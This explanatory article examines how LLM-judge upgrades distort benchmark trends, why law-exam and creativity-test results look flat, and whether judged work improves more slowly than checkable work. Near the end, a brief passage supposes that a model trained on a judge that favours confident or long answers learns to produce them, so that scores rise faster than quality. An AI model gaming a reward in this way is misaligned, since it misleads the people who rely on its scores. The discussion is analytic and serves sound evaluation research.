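Researchers can replace an outdated judge with a newer one, but the scores before and after the switch come from different graders. The tasks and rubric stay the same, so a chart of the scores may not show the change. For example, HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, while the related HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). In its notes on the August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its graders, datasets and policies change over time, so readers should generally not compare the results with scores in its earlier reports. Instead, OpenAI lists older models again in the same table.

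Suppose the answers on a benchmark vary in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a new model's answers are 3 points better on average than the old model's. The benchmark's new judge is 0.3 standard deviations stricter than the old one, so it scores every answer 3 points lower.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 57 |
| New model | 63 | 60 |

Either judge, used for both models, would show the 3-point gain. But if the old judge graded the old model and the new judge graded the new one, both published scores would be 60.

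### Three upgrades on the same proposals

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested many developers' assumption that newer judges are harsher. The study used 348 research proposals based on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Human reviewers had already rated each proposal's soundness and identified its flaws. The old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the proposals with the same prompt. The researchers kept the model files unchanged and registered their analyses before each stage. They collected 14,882 judgments, including those from follow-up tests.

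They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. The table gives results in standard deviations, except in the last column. A positive change means the new version is stricter.

| Upgrade | Change in strictness, anchors | Change in strictness, larger pool | Gap between sound and flawed anchors | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
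| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen and Mistral became more lenient, so newer judges are not always harsher. Gemma's direction is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the larger pool runs from −0.03 to +0.26.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score with a simple model:

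$$\text{score} = g(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $z$ is the judge's assessment of a proposal on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, $w$ is the weight of each criterion, $b$ raises or lowers every result, and $g$ converts the result into points. An upgrade can change any of these.

If only $b$ changes, the origin of the scale moves, so every score shifts in the same direction but the proposals stay in the same order. Qwen's upgrade was mostly a change like this. On a progress chart, it would look like a sudden step when the judge changed.

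If the weights in $w$ change relative to one another, some proposals change rank. Gemma is the clearest example. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals (by the human reviewers' ratings) 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher. These shifts nearly cancel in the average, but the gap between weak and strong proposals grew by 1.23 standard deviations. If an old AI model wrote proposals like the weak ones and a new model wrote proposals like the strong ones, grading with Gemma 4 would show a much bigger improvement than grading with Gemma 3. The bigger estimate is probably more accurate, since Gemma 4's scores followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than the other five judges' scores did.

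If $g$ becomes nearly flat, the judge gives different proposals the same score. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the larger pool. A benchmark that used this judge could show a plateau no matter how much the models improved.

The model's written comments were still specific to each proposal. When the prompt asked for a list of defects and no score, Mistral-Small 3.2 found slightly more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, which its predecessor had not done. It failed at turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt reduced the share of anchors given the most common score from 90% to 65%, but the scores were still much less spread out than the old version's. The same model's scores did not bunch up when it reviewed 48 pieces of code, so a judge that works on one benchmark may fail on another.

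The 59% replacement rate suggests that little of the old ranking survived, since two unrelated rankings would differ in about 70% of their top 30%. But Mistral-Small 3.1 was already inconsistent, replacing 38% of its own top 30% when it scored the pool a second time. Ties also affect the rate, because with 93% of proposals on one score, an arbitrary tie-break has to fill at least three quarters of the top 30%. A later comparison in the same paper gives replacement rates of 34% to 52% for the three upgrades. Gemma's upgrade replaced 35 percentage points more than repeat scoring would, Mistral's 14 more and Qwen's 12 more.

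### Why the same facts did not close the gap

A newer judge might score differently because it has more background knowledge. Qwen 3.6 correctly identified 29% of the proposals by title, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. Zhang and Yang therefore gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short packet of facts about each proposal, prepared by a model from another family. If the disagreement came from missing information, the packets should have reduced it.

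Packets of relevant facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Packets of irrelevant facts moved the scores at least as much, so the small effect seems to come from adding any packet at all. Lists of each proposal's defects reduced the gap for Qwen, but the result did not hold up in a preregistered repeat with Mistral.

The researchers conclude that the upgrades changed how the judges respond to information. Two versions may detect different things, or they may weigh the same facts differently or convert them into different scores. In an exploratory check, another language model compared the old and new judges' written reasons wherever a score had moved by at least a point. The reasons were substantively the same in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the rest, the two versions mostly cited different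 defects.

This doesn't rule out an information gap entirely. The fact packets touched on only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers found, and the defect lists touched on 29%. An expert's briefing might bring the two versions closer together.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration converts old scores into estimates of what the new judge would have given. If the new judge scores every answer 3 points lower than the old one, subtracting 3 from the old scores is enough.

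Converting old scores to the new judge's scale can't correct for a change in how proposals are ranked. Suppose the old judge weighs soundness and novelty equally. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty gets a 6, as does one with 6 for both. If the new judge gives soundness three quarters of the weight, the first proposal gets a 7 and the second still gets a 6. A formula based only on the old score of 6 can't produce both numbers. If the new judge distinguishes less finely between proposals, conversion would only turn varied old scores into nearly identical new ones.

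Recalibration was unreliable even for Qwen. A formula fitted to 24 anchors overcorrected, turning an average shift of about 0.18 standard deviations in one direction into 0.20 in the other. Fitting the formula to 80 randomly chosen proposals typically removed 81% of the average shift for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma. For both, a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the spread in shifts across individual proposals. Recalibration can help correct an average if the calibration sample resembles the answers under test, but it can't reliably predict how the new judge would score a particular answer.

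### Upgrades to other judges

The direction of a shift is just as hard to predict for commercial judges. On Zhang and Yang's anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 more lenient than the cheaper v4-flash.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same in essay marking. Twelve language models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and all five version changes he examined shifted the average mark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. That drop is 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks, so a school that changed judges between two equally good year groups would have seen a large decline. Correlation with the human marks would not have revealed the problem, since it rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Quadratic weighted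 kappa, which partly reflects severity, fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

An upgrade may be worth this disruption if the new judge is more accurate, but often there is no measurable improvement. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared a judge with the next one up in 18 cases, using Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. Only two comparisons showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both between the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the 4-billion version. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%.

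None of the MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before, and their accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The tests could have missed small gains, which may add up over several releases. GPT models improved greatly on JudgeBench between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But a new release is not necessarily a better judge, and each time a benchmark switches to one, it risks a break in its trend.

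### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Companies that use an LLM judge to monitor a product face this problem continuously. If the average score falls, the product may have got worse, or the provider may have updated the judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell which:

1. Before monitoring begins, people mark a fixed set of answers, the anchors. The team records the average gap between the judge's marks and the human ones.
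2. The judge scores a sample of the product's new answers. At regular intervals, for example after every fifth new answer, the current judge also re-marks a randomly chosen anchor.
3. One running test checks whether the scores of new answers have fallen. Another checks whether the gap on the anchors has moved in either direction.
4. If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has drifted. If the anchor test raises one, the verdict is that the judge has drifted, unless the alarm on new answers came much earlier. In that case, or if only the new answers raise an alarm, the verdict is that the system has drifted.

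A change in the anchors' scores must come from the judge, because changes to the product can't affect the anchors. The last step includes an allowance, called the guard window, because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, and the alarm for those may go off first.

Each test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that something has changed. For a judge that may have become stricter, the gambler's money after $n$ re-marked anchors is

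$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i(q - g_i)\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the gap between the judge's mark and the human mark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $q$ is its average before monitoring began, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen before $g_i$ is known. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets break even on average, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. Li's assistant-response data has five criteria, each tested in two directions, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of the simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

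Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It missed the change in the other ten. It never identified the system as the cause, but the test was easy in one respect, because a lenient judge doesn't lower the scores of new answers.

A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify as the cause of a change in scores. With a guard window of 300 answers, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in all 120 on summaries. The method also needs enough anchors to work. In a test with an artificially stricter judge, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs when it had only 50 anchors and re-marked one after every 20 answers.

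If the product and the judge both change, the method measures only the change in the judge, so the team has to correct for the new judge and then check the product again. The human marks can also go out of date if people's idea of a good answer changes.

### Keeping a trend comparable

The simplest precaution is to pin the judge by using a dated version and publishing its name. For example, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental-health subset of HealthBench, specifies the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. Pinning has no drawback at first, but the judge may become less accurate on newer models' answers, and the provider can still withdraw it unless it is an open-weight model that the evaluators have downloaded.

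When the judge has to change, the most dependable remedy is to have the new judge regrade the old models' saved answers, so that every score in the trend comes from the same judge. At Li's price of about 0.16 cents per judgment, regrading 10,000 short answers would cost about $16. Longer answers and judges that reason at length would cost more.

A small audit can show beforehand whether the new judge is usable. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 calls on anchors of known quality from the same field, with three checks in this order:

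| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the scores are the same, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use the new judge |
| Order | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's do when it scores twice | Regrade, or keep the old judge |
| Origin | More than 10% of accept/reject decisions change | Recalibrate |

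The researchers chose the thresholds partly by convention and formalised them after seeing some of the data. The order check is also stricter than their conclusions suggest. Rankings agreed less between versions than within either version for all three open-weight upgrades and for the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Applied literally, the check would have required regrading or keeping the old judge even for Qwen and GPT-5.5, where they recommend recalibration.

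An audit also can't measure the shift precisely enough to correct a trend. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the larger pool, so subtracting the anchor figure would have left more than a third of the shift uncorrected. Regrading a random sample of the old answers avoids this problem, because the sample resembles the answers in the trend.

Smaller checks are enough to detect a change. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays usually caught four of the five version changes, but the smallest, a shift of 19 points, required about 100 essays. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, with an error of no more than about 13 points in most cases. The entire study made more than 110,000 calls and cost about $460. Human marks are the main expense if a benchmark doesn't already have them.

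Providers can withdraw a grading model with little warning. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between marking the Portuguese essays and the English ones. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench, on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice, on October 14, 2026, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models. OpenAI recommends running the old and new models side by side before switching, and some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after the shutdown.

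Losing the old judge does limited harm if researchers have saved the old models' answers, since the new judge can regrade them. The researchers lose only the old judge's scores for newer models. If they saved only the scores, they would have to run the old models again, and those may be retired too. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

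## Flat scores in law exams and creativity tests: plateau or noise

A flat score may mean that the newer model is no better than the old one. It may also result from a scoring ceiling, too few observations, a change in the grading standard, or a prompt that suits one model better than another. Researchers have reported plateaus on law-school exams and creativity tests, and have published enough detail to check each explanation.

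### Law exams at the University of Maryland

Since 2023, Andrew Blair-Stanek and other University of Maryland law professors have given OpenAI's models their final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. The grades for GPT-4-turbo come from Maryland Carey Law's *Lawless Playground*, those for o3 from TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*, and those for GPT-5.5 from the same blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* The averages use the scale in the law school's *Academic Standards & Honor Code*, where an A+ counts as 4.33, an A as 4.00, an A− as 3.67, a B+ as 3.33 and a B as 3.00.

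| Model and semester | Grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, fall 2023 | three B+, one B, three B−, one C+, one D | 2.70 |
| o3, spring 2025 | three A+, one A, one A−, two B+, one B | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | two A+, three A, two A−, one B+ | 3.92 |

The average in the last row involves a small guess. The abstract on TaxProf Blog lists "three As" and then "two As", so one of the two is probably missing a minus sign. The average is 3.92 or 3.88, depending on which one it is, or 4.00 if no minus sign is missing.

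There was also a round in spring 2023, but accounts of it conflict. The Daily Record's *How Maryland’s law schools approach AI in curriculum, research* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as a B or B+ student in most classes. According to Maryland Carey Law, the fall results were better overall than the spring ones, yet averaged only about a B−.

The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse. They said the apparent plateau might match a trend on other legal benchmarks, but might also be noise in a small sample. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* quoted their sentence about a plateau but not the one about noise.

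GPT-5.5's average grade was slightly higher than o3's on any reading of the abstract. The argument that GPT-5.5 did worse rests partly on its getting one fewer A+ and partly on excusing o3's two lowest grades. o3 got a B in Administrative Law, where it did not know that the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a central case on how far courts should defer to government agencies. It got a B+ in Secured Transactions, where the professors had failed to give it a key part of the exam instructions.

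Without those two exams, o3 averages 4.00. But this correction removes low grades from only one model, and people are more likely to look for a reason to discount a grade when it is disappointing. Dropping GPT-5.5's two lowest grades as well would raise its average to about 4.05. There may be no good reason to drop them, but excluding two of eight exams is enough to change which model comes out ahead.

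#### Eight grades and little headroom

If a model's grades vary from exam to exam with a standard deviation of 0.4 grade points, the minimum detectable gain with eight exams per model is about 0.56 points. The assumed 0.4 seems slightly low, since the combined standard deviation of the actual grades for o3 and GPT-5.5 is about 0.45. That raises the minimum detectable gain to 0.63 points, more than the 0.54 points left on the scale above o3's average.

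A model that earned an A+ on every exam would still have stood out, because its grades would not have varied. A smaller improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. If GPT-5.5's true average were 4.1, almost a full grade step above o3's, a comparison of this size would show a statistically significant gain only about 30% of the time.

The measured gain was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.31 to +0.57. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of nearly a grade step to a gain that takes the model to the top of the scale.

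The earlier improvement was much easier to see. Between GPT-4-turbo and o3, the average rose by 1.09 points in about 17 months, roughly three and a half standard errors. Another year at that pace would have added nearly 0.8 points and pushed the average past the top of the scale, so the average had to rise more slowly in 2026, however good GPT-5.5 was.

The ceiling doesn't fully explain the flat scores. GPT-5.5 got less than an A+ on six of its eight exams, and the professors who graded those six evidently thought a better answer was possible. The description of its performance as well short of superhuman is right, since a model that beat every student in every course should have received eight A+s.

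#### Grading on a curve

When professors grade on a curve, they fit the grades to a target for the class, so an answer gets a high grade for being better than most of the other students' answers. Michigan State University College of Law's *Grade Curve Policy*, for example, requires first-year classes to average about 3.00 and upper-level classes about 3.33. In classes of more than 20 students, the average may deviate by 0.07 for first-year classes and 0.10 for upper-level ones.

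Grading on a curve partly protects a trend from changes in exam difficulty. If one year's contracts exam is unusually hard, the students and the model both write weaker answers, and the curve raises both grades. It doesn't correct for an exam that is hard only for the model. For example, Maryland's Administrative Law students would have learned about the end of *Chevron* in class, but o3's training data stopped too early to include it.

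The curve also makes the model's grade depend on each year's students. Suppose a class averages 3.33 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a model's answer is one standard deviation above average, which earns about 3.73. If the next year's students write answers that are a quarter of a standard deviation better, the curve still sets their average at 3.33, and the same model answer earns about 3.63. A shift of this size in every course would hide a gain nearly as large as the one measured between o3 and GPT-5.5.

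Nobody has published exam scores that would show whether Maryland's students improved, but the school's class-rank tables allow a different comparison. According to the University of Maryland School of Law, students needed an average of 3.86 in 2025 and 3.82 in 2026 to be in the top tenth of the graduating class. o3's average was below the 2025 cutoff, and GPT-5.5's was above the 2026 cutoff. This suggests a slight rise in rank rather than a plateau, but the evidence is weak because students' averages cover a whole degree, of which eight exams are a small sample.

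A change in the mix of courses can also shift a model's average. Under grading rules like Michigan State's, replacing one first-year exam in a set of eight with an upper-level one would raise the average by about 0.04 points, even if the model ranked equally well in both classes.

#### Blinding and instructions

The professors did not grade o3's answers truly blind in 2025. For the next round, they planned to have the registrar paste the AI answers into the normal exam software. Blind grading is practical, since Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, had already blind-graded ChatGPT's answers to four University of Minnesota exams alongside students' answers. ChatGPT averaged a C+, but that grade can't serve as an earlier point in the Maryland series because it was set on a different school's curve.

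If the 2026 round followed the Maryland plan, several conditions changed at once. The model would have received all the exam instructions and any new cases, which should have helped it. It would have been told to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes so that the graders couldn't identify it, and these might have lowered its score. It would also have received a syllabus or list of cases. In one 2025 trial, o3 did slightly worse when given a professor's full 70,000 words of class notes, although a single exam can't show whether the notes caused the drop.

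Blinding could raise or lower the grades, because a professor who knows that a model wrote an answer might be impressed by its fluency or might search it more carefully for errors. The only confirmed difference in model settings should have favoured GPT-5.5, which ran at extra-high reasoning while o3 ran at high.

#### Other evidence from law

The supposed plateau on other legal benchmarks has some of the same problems. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, runs a test called BigLaw Bench. In Harvey's *GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 91.7%, up from 91.0% for GPT-5.4, and got a perfect score on 43% of the tasks. The gain is small, but it covers a single model update on a test where only nine points remained.

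Pairwise comparison would avoid the A+ ceiling. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) asked 16 American law professors to write 40 questions that a contracts student might ask a tutor. The professors answered them, then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and AI answers. They preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time, and the models did about as well as the best of the professors. Short tutoring answers are easier than a final exam, and the study doesn't show whether newer models beat older ones. But professors could use the same method to blindly compare o3's saved exam answers with GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions.

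Continuing the present series would take much longer. With a standard deviation of 0.45, reliably detecting a gain of one grade step would require about 29 exams per model. Giving both models the same exams would reduce that number.

The best explanation for the flat result on the Maryland exams is that there were too few observations, on a scale with too little room for higher scores. The grading standard may also have changed, or the prompt may have been unsuitable, but neither has been shown. GPT-5.5 may have been no better than o3 at law exams, but these grades are weak evidence of that.

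### Two tests of creativity

In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave 14 language models two psychological tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied ideas. They ran the tests in February and March 2025 and found no evidence that language models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months.

In the Divergent Association Task, test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on how people use it in text, and the score is the average distance between all pairs of words. "Cat" and "dog" are close together, while "cat" and "gravity" are far apart. The researchers ran each model 100 times with each of two prompts and converted the scores to percentiles, using results from 8,907 people.

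The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a fork or a tire. The researchers asked the models for 100 uses at a time, had a scoring service based on language models rate each use's originality, and compared the results with those of 151 people. No human grader marked the models' answers on either test, so grader fatigue or rising expectations can't explain the flat scores.

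#### What was flat

The claim about progress is based mainly on comparisons with GPT-4's results in studies from 2023. On the word task, GPT-4 had averaged about the 83rd percentile, while GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as its successor, averaged the 43rd. In another 2023 study, GPT-4's raw score was 84.6, compared with 77.3 in the new test.

These differences are too large to be noise, with at least 100 responses on each side. The 43rd percentile is not a ceiling either. Either GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4 at this task, or a difference in how the studies ran the task lowered its score. The 14 models that Haase and colleagues tested did not include GPT-4, so they had no result for it under their prompts and settings.

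On the uses task, the average originality score rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3.67 in the new sample. The researchers report no significant difference (p = 0.059), but the increase was very large, about 1.4 standard deviations, and the comparison used only five objects. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.92, so the result is hard to call a plateau because most of the plausible values are substantial gains.

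#### How much a prompt can change

The two prompts for the word task gave the same rules, but only one included the test's name. The table shows average percentiles for two pairs of older and newer models from the same companies, and their results on the uses task when the prompt asked for creative and unconventional ideas.

| Model | Word task, test named | Word task, test not named | Uses task |
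|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 49 | 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 75 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 37 | 78 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 71 | 69 |

Claude 3.7 scored 4 percentile points higher than Claude 3.5 when the prompt named the test, and 25 points higher when it didn't. A researcher might have reported that Claude had stopped improving after using only the first prompt, but would have reported a large gain after using only the second. The newer model seems to have depended less on seeing the test's name.

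The choice of successor matters as much, as OpenAI's models show. Comparing the old GPT-4 results with GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-4o would have reduced the apparent fall on the word task from 40 points to 8. But GPT-4.5 did worse than GPT-4o on the uses task, so the two tests don't show a single creativity trend.

Naming the test changed GPT-4o's score by only 6 points, so that difference in wording can't explain its 40-point deficit. Other differences between the studies might, and Claude's results show that small changes to a prompt can have large effects.

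#### Variation between runs

The same model could also score very differently when given the same prompt again. On the word task, individual results across the 14 models ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. GPT-4o's results had a standard deviation of 17 percentile points. Llama 3.3 70B was the most consistent, with a standard deviation of 8, and was the only model that beat the average person every time the prompt named the test.

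With a standard deviation of 17, comparing one run of each model could reliably detect only differences of about 67 percentile points or more. With 100 runs per model, the number behind Claude's gains of 4 and 25 points, that threshold falls to about 7. But all 100 runs answer the same question, so adding runs doesn't reduce the effect of the prompt.

The study's finding about exceptional ideas has a related problem. Only 3 of 1,061 responses on the uses task (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human results. The researchers asked for 100 ideas at a time, and 1,061 single ideas would be too few for one list per model, so each "response" seems to be the average of a whole list. A list with a few brilliant ideas can still have a mediocre average, and someone who uses a model to brainstorm will usually keep the best ideas and ignore the rest.

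#### A broader test that rises

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the quality, novelty and diversity of models' outputs (diversity being how much a model's outputs differ from one another) all rose with the models' release dates. The study tested 17 models on eight tasks, including divergent thinking, creative writing, mathematics and programming. One task asks for a very short story that uses "petrol", "diesel" and "pump" in an unexpected way. Another asks for a program that solves a problem without a standard tool, such as a while loop.

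This trend also has weaknesses, because part of the rise comes from comparing small older models with large newer ones. The older models include small ones such as Mistral-7B, from 2023, which scored 0.42 out of 1 overall. Three models of similar size from 2024 scored between 0.40 and 0.46. Among the large models, Claude 3 Sonnet from March 2024 scored 0.63 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025 scored 0.64, though DeepSeek-V3, released between them, scored 0.70.

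The main results also come from a single run of each model. LLM judges helped score five of the eight tasks, and all four judges (GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) were among the models compared. Hou and colleagues checked the judges against human annotators and dropped measures on which the annotators agreed too little. They warn, however, that some measures give higher scores to text that differs from existing writing, which may favour models trained on more recent material.

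Their results by type of task help to explain the apparent conflict with the earlier study. These are the averages for the ten smaller open models and the seven largest or most advanced ones:

| Type of task | Ten smaller models | Seven leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent thinking | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Creative writing | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics and programming | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The leading models had no significant advantage in divergent thinking, where Mistral-7B scored almost as well as Claude 3 Haiku. The gap was much larger on the other tasks. The researchers suggest that companies train their models for writing, mathematics and code but pay little attention to divergent thinking.

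Haase and colleagues used only divergent-thinking tests, and on their alternative uses task a model with 7 billion parameters scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5. A test that barely separates small models from leading ones will probably show little progress from one generation to the next. Higher scores were possible, so this is not a ceiling effect. Such tests may measure something that doesn't improve much as models become more capable.

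Divergent thinking tests are also a narrow measure of creativity in people. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which divergent thinking had an average correlation of only 0.27 with other signs of creativity. It was still the strongest predictor examined, but a flat score on a word-association test is weak evidence of whether a model's short stories have improved.

The strongest case for a plateau comes from the best models on the word task. GPT-4 averaged about the 83rd percentile in 2023, and the three best models in early 2025, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and Grok beta, all averaged about the 82nd. The difference in prompts might explain this, but the other explanations fit poorly because there were plenty of runs, a fixed program did the scoring, and the models had room to improve. Leading models may really have made no progress at naming unrelated words between 2023 and early 2025.

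That conclusion does not extend to creativity in general. Scores on the uses task rose from 2023, but the task had too few objects for a reliable comparison. In *CreativityPrism*, stronger models did better at creative writing, though the trend over time partly reflects differences in model size. Both studies stop at models from spring 2025, so they can't show whether later models have improved. A direct test would give several generations of one company's models the same varied prompts, run each prompt many times, and have blind judges compare both the typical ideas and the best.

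## Whether work that must be judged is improving more slowly

Coarse scales, small samples and shifting standards can all hide progress, but judged work might also really be improving more slowly than checkable work. A plausible cause is that AI companies can give their models far more practice at tasks that a computer can mark.

### Training on checkable rewards

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored well. This takes more attempts than people can score, so training is easiest on tasks a computer can score, by running a program's tests or checking an answer against a key.

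Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task suits training if:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse

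A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet works would take years.

People can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a good set of software tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and made progress on it measurable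 by creating the scoring rubric.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also points out that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it leaves few long-running tests of judged work to compare with the easily verified ones. The list of solved benchmarks would look much the same if judged work were improving just as fast.

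Even where a computer can check the result, reinforcement learning is an expensive way to learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares how much information each kind of training provides. Picking one token out of the 50,000 that GPT-3 used takes about 16 bits, so 10,000 tokens of ordinary text could supply up to about 156,000 bits. (The real figure is lower, because much of any text is predictable.) A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learns only whether it passed gets at most one bit:

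$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of passing and $H$ is the average information in the verdict. $H$ is 1 bit when $p$ is one half but only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%, so a model that nearly always fails learns very little per attempt. Long projects yield little information per token because each attempt takes many tokens and few attempts succeed.

How much this slows progress on judged work depends on what carries over from work like programming. Practice at programming might teach a model to plan, notice its own mistakes and try another approach, which would also help with a legal memo. It might instead mostly teach tricks that work on programs with tests. Counting bits doesn't show how much carries over, because one useful habit may take few bits to learn and improve many kinds of work.

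Developers can also use an LLM judge to supply rewards for work that has no answer key, as NVIDIA did for mathematical proofs. But if the judge gives higher scores to confident prose or long answers, the model will learn to produce them. The judge's scores would then rise faster than the quality of the work.

### Epoch AI's four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

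The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers checked how well each curve predicted results over the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past results.

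On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line did clearly worse, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact pace is uncertain.

Epoch AI warns that these three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to verify. None of the four measures covers work that must be judged, so they cannot show whether it is improving more slowly.

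WeirdML complicates the explanation because a program scores it too, yet a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. If so, rapid improvement on a task requires both a computable score and training on similar tasks. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

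The study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because companies began using more of it at about the same time as they began letting models reason longer and use more computing power per answer. Longer reasoning may also help with judged work, even if no one can compute a reward for that work.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's update of November 20, 2026 covers both kinds of task. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks to METR's collection, along with some open-ended ones that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the latest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

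The models did less well on the judgment tasks. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR staff scored the designs. In another, they had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Press accounts of the evaluation-design task appear to contradict themselves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff found none of the designs useful, but also that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal also gives both results, although the article's summary line says that no model cleared the bar. The most likely explanation is that a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for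 METR to use.

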